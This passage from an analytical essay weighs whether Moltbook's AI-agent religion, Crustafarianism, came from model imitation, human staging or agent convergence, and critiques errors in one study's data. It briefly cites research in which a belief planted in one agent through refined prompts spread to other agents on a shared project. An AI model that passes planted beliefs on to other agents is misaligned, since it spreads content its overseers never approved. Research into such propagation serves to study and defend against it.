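The restart evidence also has problems. The 36.9 percent figure matches the classification in an earlier draft by Li, but in the later draft he classifies 54.8 percent of agents as irregular and keeps the old comparison. Li also writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators re-engaged, which contradicts his claim that human-influenced agents returned first. The times he gives for the shutdown and restart are almost 68 hours apart, yet he calls the gap 44 hours. In the earlier draft, he reported that content and owners' profiles supported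 the timing measure, but with more data he no longer found a significant association. He warned that he had worked quickly, with a lot of help from AI tools, and that errors might remain.

The study gives good reason to doubt that Moltbook as a whole was autonomous, but its evidence about who wrote the five tenets is much weaker.

### Imitation, staging or convergence

There are several explanations of how Crustafarianism arose, and they lead to different expectations:

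| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A model imitated science fiction and internet culture | Every theme has human antecedents, and agents that never met produce similar religions |
| A person staged it | The owner's instructions or drafts contain the main ideas |
| Agents converged on it by interacting | The tenets develop through exchanges, and other agents take them up |

Imitation explains the content well. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit posts and know science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found groups of posts with phrases such as "infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". The paper also associates the term "robotheism" with Crustafarianism, but according to ForkLog, a former musician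 had founded Robotheism in August 2025, so at least one supposed invention of the agents had a human source from only months before.

Convergence has less support, at least as an explanation of the tenets. According to the church's chronicle, the tenets were inscribed on the first day, when the prophets' seats were still being prepared. If that is accurate, other prophets could not have helped develop them, though they contributed verses later. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind Viruses* that a belief planted in one agent, such as a deep love of whales, can spread to other agents working on the same coding project. But they had refined the planted prompts over several rounds to make them spread, so their experiments don't show that agents left to themselves would develop a shared religion.

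*Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes religion on Moltbook as emerging "organically" and counts 50 communities devoted to it. But the Crustafarian community had only 51 subscribers, in a study of 27,269 agents, and the paper leaves open whether agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data. One would expect many small religions if models with similar training responded separately to similar prompts.

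Agents on Moltbook also seem to have influenced each other very little. In Li's data, an agent that received a comment from another agent reciprocated only about 1 percent of the time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interactions did not make agents more alike and that the agents formed no lasting shared references. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents shifted toward the kind of content that got upvotes. That shift could make a popular theme more common, but it wouldn't explain who first wrote the tenets.

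Imitation and staging are harder to tell apart, partly because both could be true. An owner could type "start a religion", which would make the project the owner's idea, and leave the model to synthesize the religion from its training data. If the owner also wrote the tenets, the model would have contributed little more than wording and publicity.

To find out, investigators would need the founding agent's SOUL.md, its owner's messages and its drafts from before January 29. They could then run many copies of the agent separately, with the same files but no access to Moltbook. If the copies often founded similar churches, interaction with other agents would not be needed to explain the religion. If they founded churches only when the owner's messages mentioned one, the idea would have come from the owner.
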